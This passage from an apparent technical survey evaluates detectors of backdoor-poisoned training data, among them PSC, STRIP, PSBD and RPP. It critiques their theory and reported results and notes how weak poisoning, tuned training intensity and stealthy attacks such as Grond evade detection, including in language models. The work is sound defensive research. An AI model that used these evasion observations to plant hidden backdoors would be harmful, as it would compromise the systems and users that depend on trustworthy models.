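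Hou and colleagues also have to show that the target class has the widest cloud. They argue that a backdoor lets a tiny trigger push the features of any image into the target class, which is possible only if the target cloud is wider than the others. This step treats the trigger's effect as linear because, they say, the trigger's norm is far below 1. But on a mid-grey background, their own BadNets trigger, a 3 × 3 black-and-white patch, changes 27 colour values by 0.5 each, which gives a norm of about 2.6. The argument also requires the trigger to work at practically every point in the feature space, but training only makes it work on images that resemble the training data.

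Their experiments with single layers only partly agree with the theorem. The table gives the share of clean CIFAR-10 images that the model assigned to the target class after they amplified one layer.

| Layer and multiplier | BadNets | WaNet | BATT | Adaptive-Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First layer, ×10 | 100% | 53.5% | 38.8% | 0% |
| First layer, ×100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Fifteenth layer, ×10 | 16.3% | 100% | 100% | 89.7% |
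| Fifteenth layer, ×100,000 | 29.0% | 100% | 100% | 96.5% |

Most of the entries approach 100%. The exceptions are BadNets in the fifteenth layer and Adaptive-Patch in the first, where the share had almost stopped rising by a multiplier of 1,000, so a larger multiplier would probably not help. Hou and colleagues cite this instability as their reason for amplifying many layers slightly instead of one layer by a large factor. The detector uses this many-layer version, which the theorem doesn't cover.

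A more basic difficulty is that the theorem predicts the target label for every input, so clean images of the target class should keep their labels too, and a detector that relied on this effect would flag all of them. Under BadNets, PSC flags almost none of these clean images, so something else must separate them from the triggered images.

### Results on test images

Hou and colleagues kept the detector's settings the same throughout their main experiments. The table gives the AUROC for test images.

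| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | ImageNet subset, 200 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.000 | 0.968 | 1.000 |
| Blend | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.989 |
| PhysicalBA | 0.972 | 0.940 | 0.994 |
| IAD | 0.983 | 0.970 | 0.994 |
| WaNet | 0.984 | 0.986 | 0.967 |
| ISSBA | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| BATT | 0.999 | 0.969 | 0.998 |
| Average as printed | 0.992 | 0.969 | 0.990 |

The individual figures average 0.991 on CIFAR-10 and 0.965 on GTSRB. PSC also detects Blend, which plain pixel scaling barely detected in the same experiments. The printed averages for TeCo, the best of the other methods, are between 0.858 and 0.908.

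PSC averaged an AUROC of 0.978 against six further attacks on CIFAR-10. Its lowest score was 0.939 on Narcissus, a clean-label attack on which SPC scored 0.673. PSC's AUROC was also at least 0.93 in every test on two other convolutional networks, PreActResNet-18 and MobileNet.

Hou and colleagues also repeated the BadNets, WaNet and BATT attacks with each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target. The average AUROC for each attack stayed above 0.96, so the method's ranking of images does not depend on their usual target class, "airplane".

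### Clean images of the target class

How many clean images of the target class PSC flags depends heavily on the attack. The table gives the shares for CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Target class | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.2% | 1.9% |
| Blend | 18.3% | 2.6% |
| PhysicalBA | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| WaNet | 69.2% | 8.2% |
| ISSBA | 17.2% | 0.6% |
| BATT | 0.9% | 6.9% |
| SRA | 0.5% | 10.1% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 4.3% | 3.0% |

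SPC flagged more than half of the clean target-class images under all of these attacks. PSC did so only under WaNet. Under BadNets, BATT and SRA, PSC flagged a smaller share of the target class than of the other classes.

To find out why the target class often escapes, Hou and colleagues looked at 30 of its clean images for each of several attacks. The amplified models' confidence had moved to one other label, usually a class that is hard to classify, such as "cat". Hou and colleagues call this unexpected and leave the explanation to future work. It contradicts the theorem's picture, in which all predictions move towards the target label, but it helps the defender. If clean airplanes are classified as cats while triggered images are still classified as airplanes, the trigger itself must be keeping the prediction unchanged. Under WaNet, however, most clean airplanes are still classified as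 airplanes, as the theorem would predict.

WaNet's AUROC of 0.984 hides this weakness because the target class makes up only a tenth of the clean test images. Even if PSC ranked every clean image from the other nine classes below all the triggered ones, an overall AUROC that high would require at least 0.84 against the target class alone. The clean images it flags must therefore tend to score slightly lower than the triggered ones. A threshold above 0.9 might separate some of them, but Hou and colleagues tried only thresholds between 0.5 and 0.9.

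### Cleaning a training set

For the training-set task, Hou and colleagues trained a model on the suspect dataset in the standard way and scored the training images with it. They tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 and compared PSC with MSPC, the masked pixel test, and with Cognitive Distillation. Cognitive Distillation finds the smallest part of each image that preserves the model's prediction and treats an unusually small part as suspicious.

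| Attack | Method | AUROC | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | MSPC | 0.980 | 100% | 14.4% |
| | Cognitive Distillation | 0.980 | 89.5% | 5.2% |
| | PSC | 1.000 | 100% | 6.6% |
| WaNet | MSPC | 0.747 | 55.1% | 18.6% |
| | Cognitive Distillation | 0.710 | 30.3% | 12.1% |
| | PSC | 0.998 | 100% | 8.1% |
| BATT | MSPC | 0.986 | 99.1% | 13.1% |
| | Cognitive Distillation | 0.767 | 40.3% | 11.7% |
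| | PSC | 0.994 | 100% | 7.9% |

PSC found all the poisoned examples in each case. The WaNet result is the most impressive, because Hou and colleagues used the harder version of the attack, with correctly labelled warped images.

They describe the false positive rate on training images as close to 0%, but their own figures are between 6.6% and 8.1%. Test-image results would have been a poor guide to these rates, since they come to 1.7% for BadNets and 14.3% for WaNet when weighted by class size.

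Hou and colleagues then removed the flagged images and trained new models on the rest. The table also gives the accuracy of the backdoored models from their main experiments, for comparison.

| Attack | Images removed | Attack success after retraining | Accuracy of backdoored model | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7,985 | 0.5% | 92.9% | 89.3% |
| WaNet | 9,119 | 0.2% | 94.8% | 87.8% |
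| BATT | 8,536 | 0.9% | 93.9% | 86.0% |

The paper's text gives attack success as below 0.5% in all three cases. This is true only for WaNet, but all three attacks clearly failed. Accuracy fell by 4 to 8 percentage points, not much better than the 6 to 9 points that Pal and colleagues lost with MSPC. If each dataset held 5,000 poisoned images, between 37% and 45% of the removed images were clean.

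Losing 7–9% of the clean images at random should reduce a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by much less than that. The false alarms may be concentrated in particular classes, or the retraining may have differed from the original training in some other way. A breakdown of the false alarms by class would help to decide between these explanations, but Hou and colleagues give one only for test images. They also didn't test Blend or any clean-label attack in this setting. PSC had an advantage in the comparison with MSPC because it could use clean images.

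### An independent test on uneven data

Lin and colleagues tested PSC on training sets with more attacks and a different network, PreActResNet-18. On balanced CIFAR-10 with BadNets, it found 99.4% of the poison and flagged 4.5% of the clean images, close to the original result. When the target class was larger than the other nine, performance fell:

| Size of the largest class | BadNets: TPR / FPR | Average of ten attacks: TPR / FPR |
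|---|---|---|
| 2 times each other class | 95.3% / 6.8% | 87% / 13% |
| 100 times each other class | 85.4% / 12.0% | 63% / 19% |

Averaged across the attacks, PSC found more poison and flagged fewer clean images than either SPC or MSPC at the milder imbalance. At the stronger one, PSC still found the most poison on average, but MSPC flagged fewer clean images. When one class was 200 times the size of the others, PSC found only 51.7% of the BadNets poison and flagged 17.8% of the clean images.

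The choice of layers could explain part of this decline. If the clean reference images have the same imbalance as the training set, about 92% of them belong to the target class when it is 100 times the size of the others. The error can then pass 60% only once the model stops predicting the target class for most of that class's images. That may take so much amplification that the model stops predicting it for poisoned images too. Lin and colleagues don't describe the reference set they used for PSC, so this is a guess. Using a balanced reference set would be a simple way to test it.

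Other recent assessments of PSC are mixed. *TED++* (2025), which introduces a rival detector, lists PSC among the most effective defences for screening inputs. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that PSC detected three established attacks but missed Grond, an attack designed to leave little trace in a model's parameters.

### What the method requires

The main drawback for someone cleaning a training set is the need for clean images. Hou and colleagues needed only 25 for most of the attacks they tried, but a method that needs even a few fails the first condition that Pal and colleagues set. The suspect dataset itself might work in place of the clean images. If 10% of its images are poisoned and their predicted labels never change, an error of 60% on the whole dataset corresponds to about 67% on the clean part, so the procedure would stop only slightly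 later. Hou and colleagues leave a version without clean data to future work.

PSC also requires access to the model's parameters, so unlike SPC, it can't be used in a firewall in front of someone else's online service. A defender who trained the scoring model already has that access. Predicting with the five amplified models takes five times as much memory or time as predicting with one. This matters for a firewall that must respond immediately, but very little for a defender who has just trained a whole network.

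The dependence on batch normalisation is harder to avoid. Many transformers use layer normalisation, which has similar learned parameters but recomputes the mean and standard deviation for each image. This would cancel much of the amplification from earlier layers, so multiplying the learned parameters by 1.5 may not have the same effect. Hou and colleagues tested only convolutional networks.

Pixel scaling can be applied to any architecture, but it is not a reliable substitute for scaling the model. In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it against three attacks on vision transformers and measured an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.81. Their own detector uses no scaling and checks for unusual patterns in the attention weights, which determine how much each part of the image contributes to the result.

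*Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) applies amplification to text-to-image diffusion models. In these models, the prompt influences the picture through cross-attention layers. The method multiplies the output of selected cross-attention layers by several factors and measures how far the model's response shifts. It learns the normal range of shifts from a small set of clean inputs and judges a new input by how far its shifts are from the centre of that range. Amplification can therefore work without batch normalisation, although this method, like PSC, still needs clean examples.

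## Consistency under other disturbances

Brightening an image is one of several ways to test whether a model's prediction depends on a trigger. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019), which came four years before the pixel-scaling test, overlays other images on the suspect one. *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) leaves the image unchanged and switches off random parts of the network. RPP, a detector by Lin and colleagues, is built around random noise. SD-FCT rotates and distorts the image, Cognitive Distillation removes as much of it as possible, and confusion training trains the model on random labels.

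| Method | Disturbance | Sign of poison | Clean data | Assumption about the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Blend the image with others | Model stays confident | Images to blend in and to set the threshold | It works on any image and survives blending |
| SD-FCT | Rotate or distort the image | Features change a lot | None | Moving the pixels breaks it |
| Cognitive Distillation | Remove most of the image | A very small part is enough | Images to set the threshold | A small part of it is enough |
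| Confusion training | Train on random labels | Example still fits its label | A small set to mislabel | The model keeps it after losing ordinary features |
| PSBD | Switch off parts of the network | Confidence hardly falls | Unlabelled images, 5% of the training set's size | The model needs few of its units to recognise it |
| RPP | Add random noise to the image | Probabilities hardly change | About 100 images | It survives strong noise |

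### Overlaying other images

STRIP blends the suspect image with clean images, one at a time. In Gao and colleagues' example, a model trained on handwritten digits gives different labels to an 8 blended with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. When the 8 carries the trigger, a small square in the corner, the model labels all four blends "7", the attacker's target.

The score uses entropy, which is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one class and high when it spreads the probability over several. With $N$ blends, where $y_{n,i}$ is the probability of class $i$ for blend $n$,

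$$H(x)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_i y_{n,i}\log_2 y_{n,i}.$$

A blend with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for two classes contributes 0.08 bits of entropy to the average, and an even split contributes 1 bit. A low average suggests a trigger.

Gao and colleagues describe this as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula averages the entropies of the model's predictions for each blend. If the model labelled four blends of a clean 8 as four different digits, each with 99% confidence, the score would be as low as if it had labelled them all "7" with the same confidence. STRIP therefore measures how uncertain the model is about each blend, not whether the labels agree. It can still work because models are often uncertain about a blend of two clean images.

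To set the threshold, the defender scores some clean images, fits a normal distribution to the scores, and picks the value that only 1% of clean scores should fall below. With this threshold and 100 blends per image, the method missed none of the triggered images on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and 1.85% of those with the square on MNIST. It also worked when the trigger was a Hello Kitty picture laid over the whole image at 70% transparency, so the trigger doesn't have to be a small patch.

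Gao and colleagues designed STRIP as a firewall and assumed that the attacker would never share the poisoned training data. They also restricted it to triggers that work on any image. A trigger that works only on some classes might fail when the input is blended with an image from another class, and the model's confidence would then no longer reveal the trigger.

Pal and colleagues later applied STRIP to training images, blending each with 100 clean images in equal proportions. The table compares STRIP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 with those of SD-FCT and MSPC, the masked pixel-scaling test. The poisoning rate is 10%, except for Adaptive-Blend, where it is 0.3%.

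| Attack | STRIP | SD-FCT | MSPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 |
| Blend | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.953 |
| Label-consistent | 0.989 | 0.542 | 0.954 |
| TUAP | 0.986 | 0.692 | 0.928 |
| Trojan | 0.995 | 0.861 | 0.955 |
| WaNet | 0.896 | 0.412 | 0.933 |
| DFST | 0.768 | 0.886 | 0.575 |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.138 | 0.423 | 0.905 |
| Average | 0.846 | 0.721 | 0.894 |

STRIP beats MSPC on six of the eight attacks, but MSPC has the higher average only because of Adaptive-Blend. Without that attack, STRIP would average 0.947 and MSPC 0.893.

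STRIP has an AUROC of 0.138 on Adaptive-Blend, so it ranks the images in nearly the reverse of the right order. This may be because the attack's training images carry a weakened trigger, and blending them equally with another image halves the trigger's remaining strength. The target label also depends on the image's content, which blending weakens too. A clean image still has its ordinary features after blending, and the model may remain more confident about it. Reversing the score would give an AUROC of 0.862, but a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell when to reverse it.

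Other teams' results for STRIP against Adaptive-Blend vary with the set-up. Li and colleagues found that it caught only 1.4% of the poisoned images at a 1% poisoning rate. Lin and colleagues found that it caught 81% on mildly imbalanced data, but also flagged 26% of the clean images.

### Two very different results for WaNet

In the CIFAR-10 results above, STRIP scores 0.896 on WaNet, the warping attack, but Guo and colleagues measured 0.475, no better than chance. The gap is also wide on Tiny ImageNet, where Pal and colleagues report 0.996 and Guo and colleagues 0.501.

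Guo and colleagues think that STRIP fails because it assumes that the trigger is static or the same for every image. This explains its failure on ISSBA, which hides different noise in each image, better than its failure on WaNet, which can use the same warp for every image. It doesn't explain why STRIP did so well for Pal and colleagues.

The version of the attack probably matters more. Pal and colleagues trained without correctly labelled warped images. Li and colleagues included them, and STRIP found 5% of the WaNet poison while flagging 10% of the clean images. A model trained with these images relies on the exact warp, which blending in a second image could easily obscure, while a model trained without them may respond to cruder traces of warping that survive the blending. Guo and colleagues also tested images that the model had not trained on, so the version of the attack is not the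 only difference.

### Rotation, minimal masks and random labels

SD-FCT, which Chen, Wu and Wang proposed in 2022, measures how far an image's features inside the network move under a simple transformation. It treats a large movement, rather than consistency, as a sign of poison. In the tests above, Pal and colleagues used random rotations of up to 180 degrees and random affine transformations, which shift, stretch or slant an image.

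SD-FCT works if the transformation disrupts the trigger. When a rotation moves the BadNets patch out of its corner, the model may go back to representing a frog as a frog instead of an automobile, so the image's features change a lot. In a clean-label attack, the image really does show an automobile, so disrupting the trigger changes the features much less. That could explain why SD-FCT is perfect on BadNets and close to chance on the label-consistent attack.

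SD-FCT needs no clean images, but it needs two thresholds to sort the data into poisoned, clean and uncertain examples. Its designers used the sorted examples to retrain or repair a model, so they did not need to identify every poisoned one. The AUROC figures are therefore based on a stricter standard than the method was designed to meet.

Cognitive Distillation searches for the smallest mask that preserves the model's prediction for an image. The mask may have to keep most of the dog in a clean picture of a dog, but only a few pixels of the trigger in a poisoned one. An image's score is the total size of its mask, and the defender sets the threshold from the mean and standard deviation of clean images' scores. Because each image has its own mask, rather than sharing one as in MSPC, the trigger can move or vary between images, but the defender must solve a new optimisation problem for every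 example.

Cognitive Distillation can detect a large trigger if a small part of it is enough to make the model respond. In Li and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, it found 98% of the examples poisoned with Blend, whose trigger covers the whole image. On GTSRB, the traffic-sign dataset, it found only 46%. The model may need only a fragment of a plain road sign to identify it, which would make clean images look more like poisoned ones.

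Confusion training, which Qi and co-workers introduced in 2023, disturbs what the model has learned. The defender trains the model on the suspect data together with a small clean set that carries random labels. These labels contradict the ordinary link between an image's content and its label, so the model gradually loses that link. The clean set contains no triggers, so it doesn't contradict the link between trigger and target label. Examples whose given labels the model still predicts are therefore likely to be poisoned. The method requires the model to retain the trigger link while losing the ordinary one, which may not happen if the trigger works only in combination with the image's content.

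### Switching off parts of the network

Dropout switches off a random share of a network's units, normally during training to prevent overfitting. PSBD applies it only when scoring images, on a model trained without it. Like PSC, which amplifies a model's parameters, PSBD disturbs the model rather than the image.

Li and colleagues began with an existing measure of uncertainty. They ran each image through the network several times with different units switched off and took the standard deviation of the network's confidence in the most likely class. They expected this to be lower for poisoned images, because a trigger is easier to learn than an object. It was lower for BadNets on CIFAR-10, but WaNet's poisoned images sometimes scored as high as clean ones, or higher.

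They suspected that dropout alone left too many ordinary image features intact, so they multiplied the pixel values by three, as in the pixel-scaling test, before measuring the uncertainty under dropout. As they had hoped, for most attacks the uncertainty was then about the same for clean training images as for clean images the model had never seen. This would make it easier to set a threshold using held-out images.

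However, the combination did not reliably separate poisoned images from clean ones. For WaNet, the gap between poisoned and clean training images became even smaller, probably because brightening damages the warp as well as the object, so adding it to dropout makes the poisoned images less stable too. For the label-consistent attack and Adaptive-Blend, the poisoned images were only slightly less uncertain than the clean ones. A defender would also have to choose the multiplier without knowing the attack, and Li and colleagues abandoned the idea.

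Looking at which labels changed worked better. For a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and $k$ runs with dropout, the shift ratio $\sigma(\mathcal{D})$ is the share of runs in which the predicted label differs from the one without dropout. In the BadNets and WaNet models, there was a dropout rate at which the shift ratio was around 0.8 for clean images and close to 0 for poisoned ones. Almost all the clean images whose predicted label changed moved to the target label. In a model without a backdoor, about 60% of the clean training images whose label changed moved to class 3 ("cat"). Amplifying the parameters in the PSC tests had a similar effect on clean images of the target class.

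The final score measures the loss of confidence, because some clean images keep their label but become much less certain. If $c$ is the label predicted without dropout, $P_c(x;\theta)$ is the original model's confidence in it, and $\theta'_1,\dots,\theta'_k$ are the versions with units switched off, the prediction shift uncertainty is

$$\mathrm{PSU}(x)=P_c(x;\theta)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}P_c(x;\theta'_i).$$

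Suppose the model is 98% confident that a clean picture shows a ship, and its confidence in "ship" falls to 10%, 25% and 4% in three runs with dropout. The average is 13%, a drop of 85 percentage points, so the score is 0.85. For a poisoned picture of a frog, the model's confidence in "automobile" might start at 100% and stay at 99%, 97% and 98%, which gives a score of 0.02. A low score suggests that an example may be poisoned.

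The defender also has to choose the dropout rate. Too little dropout leaves every prediction unchanged, and too much changes the predictions for poisoned images as well. PSBD uses clean validation images, which need no labels, to find a rate at which their shift ratio is near 0.8. It then looks for the largest gap between the shift ratios of the validation images and the whole training set. If 10% of the training set is poison that never shifts and the rest shifts 80% of the time, the whole set has a ratio of 0.72. The gap of 0.08 suggests that the set contains poison, but the defender doesn't yet know which images are poisoned.

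PSBD flags every training image that scores below the 25th percentile of the clean validation images. If clean training images scored like the validation images, the method would flag a quarter of them, whether or not the data contained poison. The measured rate on CIFAR-10 is 10–18%. One reason may be that the score can't exceed the model's original confidence. The model is less confident about images it has not trained on, which lowers some of the validation scores and therefore the threshold.

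### Why clean images move to the target label

Li and colleagues attribute these shifts to what they call neuron bias. In their account, training biases parts of the network towards certain classes, and a backdoor creates an especially strong bias towards the target class. Dropout removes many of the features that distinguish a clean image of a ship from images of other objects, so the model's prediction depends more on this bias.

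To test the idea, Li and colleagues compared the last convolutional layer's features for a clean image and a copy with the BadNets trigger. The two sets of features differed clearly without dropout and became almost identical with it. They say this confirms their hypothesis, but one image pair can only illustrate it.

It is also unclear what the test detects. If the network hardly distinguishes clean images from triggered ones under dropout, a triggered image may keep the target label even if the trigger did not survive the disturbance, because nearly every image gets that label. Clean images of the target class would keep their label for the same reason, and PSBD would flag them.

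The CIFAR-10 results fit this worry. The false positive rates for BadNets, WaNet and ISSBA are between 10% and 12%, and the target class makes up about 10% of the clean data. Counting false positives by class would show whether they are the clean images from the target class. The Tiny ImageNet results are more reassuring because predictions for clean images tended to change to a class other than the target. A general bias towards the target label therefore can't be the main reason poisoned images keep their predictions.

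The table gives true and false positive rates from Li and colleagues' main comparison. They trained ResNet-18 models and averaged ten runs. The poisoning rate is 10%, except for Adaptive-Blend, where it is 2% on Tiny ImageNet and 1% on the other datasets.

| Attack | PSBD | STRIP | Cognitive Distillation | SPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 100% / 10.4% | 100% / 11.3% | 99.8% / 15.8% | 100% / 20.5% |
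| CIFAR-10, Blend | 100% / 13.5% | 99.3% / 11.8% | 97.6% / 15.6% | 93.9% / 24.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 98.3% / 17.1% | 99.6% / 11.2% | 99.9% / 16.1% | 92.1% / 22.7% |
| CIFAR-10, label-consistent | 99.2% / 13.0% | 99.4% / 11.7% | 96.2% / 15.9% | 88.9% / 23.7% |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 100% / 11.6% | 5.0% / 10.1% | 86.3% / 14.4% | 86.9% / 25.1% |
| CIFAR-10, ISSBA | 100% / 11.3% | 77.4% / 12.0% | 96.5% / 15.7% | 93.9% / 29.0% |
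| CIFAR-10, Adaptive-Blend | 98.2% / 18.4% | 1.4% / 6.9% | 43.2% / 16.7% | 72.1% / 25.7% |
| GTSRB, average of the seven | 95.5% / 19.2% | 61.4% / 9.9% | 50.3% / 18.5% | 45.4% / 33.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet, average of the seven | 92.9% / 12.1% | 53.8% / 9.5% | 73.4% / 16.7% | 72.2% / 25.1% |

PSBD's advantage is that it performs consistently across attacks. STRIP does about as well on four of the CIFAR-10 attacks, but PSBD also finds nearly all the poison from WaNet and Adaptive-Blend. Its lowest true positive rate on any dataset is 84%, for the label-consistent attack on Tiny ImageNet. Its false positive rates are no better than those MSPC gets in other teams' tests on CIFAR-10, and on datasets with 200 classes they are worse than MSPC's usual rate of about 0.6%.

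A defender would find some of the set-up hard to reproduce. Li and colleagues trained most of the CIFAR-10 models without data augmentation, but used it for Adaptive-Blend to raise the attack success rate above 85%. A defender doesn't know which attack is present and can't measure its success rate. PSBD's rule is to add augmentation when the model generalises poorly, which a defender can check, but the same dataset may need augmentation under one attack but not another. The method also needs 2,500 clean images for CIFAR-10. They don't need labels, but someone has to make sure that none contains a trigger.

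### Random noise and a certificate

RPP, short for randomized probability perturbation, adds Gaussian noise to an image and measures how much the model's probabilities change. If $p_y(x)$ is the probability of class $y$ and $\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_J$ are random noise patterns, the score is

$$\tilde{\Delta}P(x)=\frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\max_y\big|p_y(x)-p_y(x+\epsilon_j)\big|.$$

Suppose noise lowers the probability of "ship" from 0.9 to 0.3 and raises "airplane" from 0.05 to 0.5. This noise pattern adds the largest change, 0.6, to the image's score. Lin and colleagues use three noise patterns per image and flag images with unusually low scores.

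On a mildly imbalanced version of CIFAR-10, RPP found 91% of the images poisoned by WaNet and 89% of those poisoned by ISSBA, while flagging 9% and 11% of the clean images, respectively. These tests used strong noise, with a standard deviation of 1.0.

RPP comes with two mathematical guarantees. One concerns false alarms and uses conformal prediction, a way of setting thresholds from the ranks of known examples. With 100 clean images and an error setting $\alpha$ of 0.05, the threshold is the sixth-lowest clean score. If a new clean image comes from the same distribution, it is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands among the lowest six is 6/101, or about 6%, in line with the paper's bound of $\alpha+1/(n+1)$ for $n$ clean images. (Another theorem in the paper implies a limit of 4%, which is too low by this reasoning.)

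The measured rates are often far higher. For BadNets, the false positive rate ranged from 5.9% to 29.6% on CIFAR-10 and reached 31.2% on Tiny ImageNet. An unlucky choice of 100 clean images can't explain this, because the true rate should vary by only about two percentage points from one choice to another. The clean images that RPP scored must therefore have behaved differently from the reference images, so the condition behind the guarantee did not hold. The model had trained on the scored images but possibly not on the reference images, and the two groups may also have contained different mixes of classes.

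The other guarantee, the certificate, says that RPP will detect a poisoned image if its trigger is large enough:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2\ge\sigma\left[\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta)-\Phi^{-1}(\bar p_t)\right].$$

Here $\lVert\delta\rVert_2$ is the size of the trigger, $\sigma$ is the noise level, and $p$ is the probability of the target label for the triggered image. $\bar p_t$ is an upper limit on how often the model gives the target label to noisy copies of the clean image, and $\zeta$ is an upper limit on the triggered image's RPP score. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma=1$, $p-\zeta=0.5$ and $\bar p_t=0.1$, any trigger of size 1.28 or more meets the condition. The theorem also assumes that noise lowers the target label's probability on a triggered image.

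A large trigger doesn't guarantee a stable prediction, however. It might work only when its pixels match the pattern exactly. Noise would then destroy the prediction, the score would be close to 1, and RPP would miss the image. The theorem can rule this out only through $\zeta$. If $\zeta$ is below the detection threshold, RPP flags the image by definition, and the size condition adds nothing. The defender can't observe $\zeta$ directly, so Lin and colleagues estimate it with the threshold itself. This amounts to assuming the stability that the certificate should establish, so the case for RPP depends on its measured results.

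Lin and colleagues designed RPP for data like their imbalanced versions of CIFAR-10. The table gives averages over the ten attacks, calculated from the individual results.

| Method | Target class 2 times each other class: TPR / FPR | Target class 100 times each other class: TPR / FPR |
|---|---|---|
| RPP | 91% / 11% | 71% / 13% |
| PSC | 87% / 13% | 63% / 19% |
| Confusion training | 75% / 13% | 4% / 6% |
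| STRIP | 51% / 20% | 24% / 21% |

RPP has the best average at both levels of imbalance, though its lead over PSC is modest at the milder one. Confusion training almost stops working under the stronger imbalance, where it finds no poison from seven of the ten attacks.

Lin and colleagues argue that RPP works on imbalanced data because it scores each image separately and its threshold adapts to the model. The threshold falls from around 0.5 on balanced data to about 0.001 when the largest class is 200 times the size of the others. A model trained on such data probably predicts the largest class for almost anything, so its probabilities for clean images of that class hardly change under noise. Lowering the threshold to match the scores can't restore the difference between clean and poisoned images, which may be why RPP still misses 29% of the poison when the largest class is 100 times the size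 of the others.

### Disturbing text

For text, which has no pixel values to multiply, Gao and colleagues suggest replacing some words at random and checking whether the prediction changes. If a review contains a trigger word, most altered copies will still contain it, so the model should keep giving the target label. For example, replacing five random words in a twenty-word review leaves a single trigger word in place three times out of four.

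Gao and colleagues did not test this. Clean text could cause false alarms much as dark objects do under pixel scaling, because a review full of praise stays positive after losing five words. A trigger that depends on a whole phrase would also be easier to disrupt than a single-word trigger. If the phrase has five words, replacing five of the text's twenty words leaves it intact only about one time in five. Peng and co-workers have built a detector for pre-trained language models on a related idea, the consistency of the discrepancies that such perturbations cause.

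## Weak poisoning and attackers who know the test

Every detector described so far, from pixel scaling to dropout, looks for predictions that stay the same because of a trigger. This works only if the scoring model has learned to rely on the trigger. Most published tests use poisoning rates of 5–10% and strong triggers, which ensure that reliance and push the attack success rate close to 100%. A real attacker might use less poison or a fainter trigger, or might design the attack to evade a detector whose method is public.

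### What a half-learned trigger does to the score

If a model has learned a trigger only weakly, it may still predict "frog" for a new picture of a frog with the trigger on it. That prediction depends on the frog's shape, so it changes under scaling, noise or dropout about as easily as the prediction for a clean frog, and a consistency test won't detect the trigger.

Detection can fail in a different way on training examples, because the scoring model has already trained on them. A large network can learn to label the doctored frog "automobile" by memorising the picture, even if it hardly uses the trigger. A memorised label probably depends on many fine details, so a mild disturbance may be enough to change it. Clean frogs keep their labels more easily because the model has seen thousands of similar pictures with the same label. Poisoned examples would then look less consistent than clean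 ones. None of the tests measured this directly, but it would explain why some detectors have an AUROC far below 0.5 on certain attacks, since a missing signal alone would give about 0.5.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that scaled prediction consistency (SPC) requires the attacked network to overfit its poisoned examples, and that detection may get much worse when the attack success rate is low. Their theorem has the same weakness, since it assumes that half of the training data is poisoned.

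*Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2025) found a similar problem in language models. It tested detectors that judge whether a whole model has a backdoor, and their success depended heavily on how intensely the attacker had trained the model on poisoned data. The backdoor was much harder to detect when this training was either gentler or more aggressive than the default. An attacker who releases a finished model can choose that intensity. But a defender who is cleaning a dataset trains the scoring model, so the attacker can weaken the backdoor only by changing the data.

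### Pixel scaling with 200 poisoned images

Guo and colleagues tested SPC against BadNets on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates as low as 0.4%, or 200 of the 50,000 training images. At that rate, the attack succeeded on fewer than 70% of triggered test images. SPC's AUROC was above 0.95 on the triggered images that the model assigned to the target class, and above 0.8 on all triggered images.

The two figures fit the idea that a consistency test sees only triggers that work. AUROC over all triggered images is the average of the AUROC for the successful and the unsuccessful ones, weighted by their numbers. If the success rate were exactly 70% and the two AUROCs exactly 0.95 and 0.8, the unsuccessful images would have an AUROC $a$ with

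$$0.7\times 0.95+0.3\,a=0.8,$$

which gives $a=0.45$. The published values are only bounds, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that SPC can't tell a triggered image that fails from a clean one.

This hardly matters for a firewall, where 0.95 is the relevant figure because a triggered input that the model classifies correctly does no harm. The figure for all triggered images is a better guide for someone cleaning a training set. They need to find every poisoned example, including those whose trigger has little effect on the scoring model, because each one helps the next model learn the trigger.

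Even that figure comes from test images. In a training set, the model usually predicts the target label for a poisoned example whether or not it uses the trigger, because it has trained on that label. The defender can't separate the examples where the trigger works from those the model has memorised, so the value of 0.95 for successful triggers does not carry over to training sets. Guo and colleagues conclude that SPC resists attacks with low poisoning rates. Their experiment supports this for a firewall, but it did not test detection in a training set.

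### Halving the poison

Pal and colleagues varied the poisoning rate for training images. The table compares the true positive rates of SPC and MSPC, their masked version of the test, on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates of 10% and 5%. Brackets show standard deviations over three runs, in percentage points.

| Attack | SPC, 10% poison | SPC, 5% poison | MSPC, 10% poison | MSPC, 5% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
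| BadNets | 56.9% (29.6) | 68.0% (9.3) | 100% (0) | 100% (0) |
| Blend | 12.7% (0.7) | 12.8% (1.3) | 99.9% (0.1) | 83.1% (18.4) |
| Label-consistent | 93.7% (0.4) | 93.1% (1.0) | 99.6% (0.6) | 98.4% (2.3) |
| TUAP | 58.8% (5.3) | 40.9% (16.3) | 99.0% (1.3) | 85.9% (13.8) |
| Trojan | 55.8% (2.6) | 60.8% (2.8) | 100% (0) | 99.9% (0.1) |
| WaNet | 43.9% (5.2) | 46.5% (2.8) | 87.9% (17.0) | 99.9% (0.1) |

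SPC finds about the same share of the poisoned examples at a 5% poisoning rate as at 10% for most attacks, with TUAP the main exception. For those attacks, the model still seems to learn the trigger well enough at 5%, and the raw signal stays about as strong as at 10%.

MSPC's drop on Blend must therefore have another cause, most likely the mask. Judging by SPC's rates, when the poisoning rate falls from 10% to 5%, the share of poison among the first images flagged under Blend falls from about 7% to about 3.5%, so the mask is learned from less poison.

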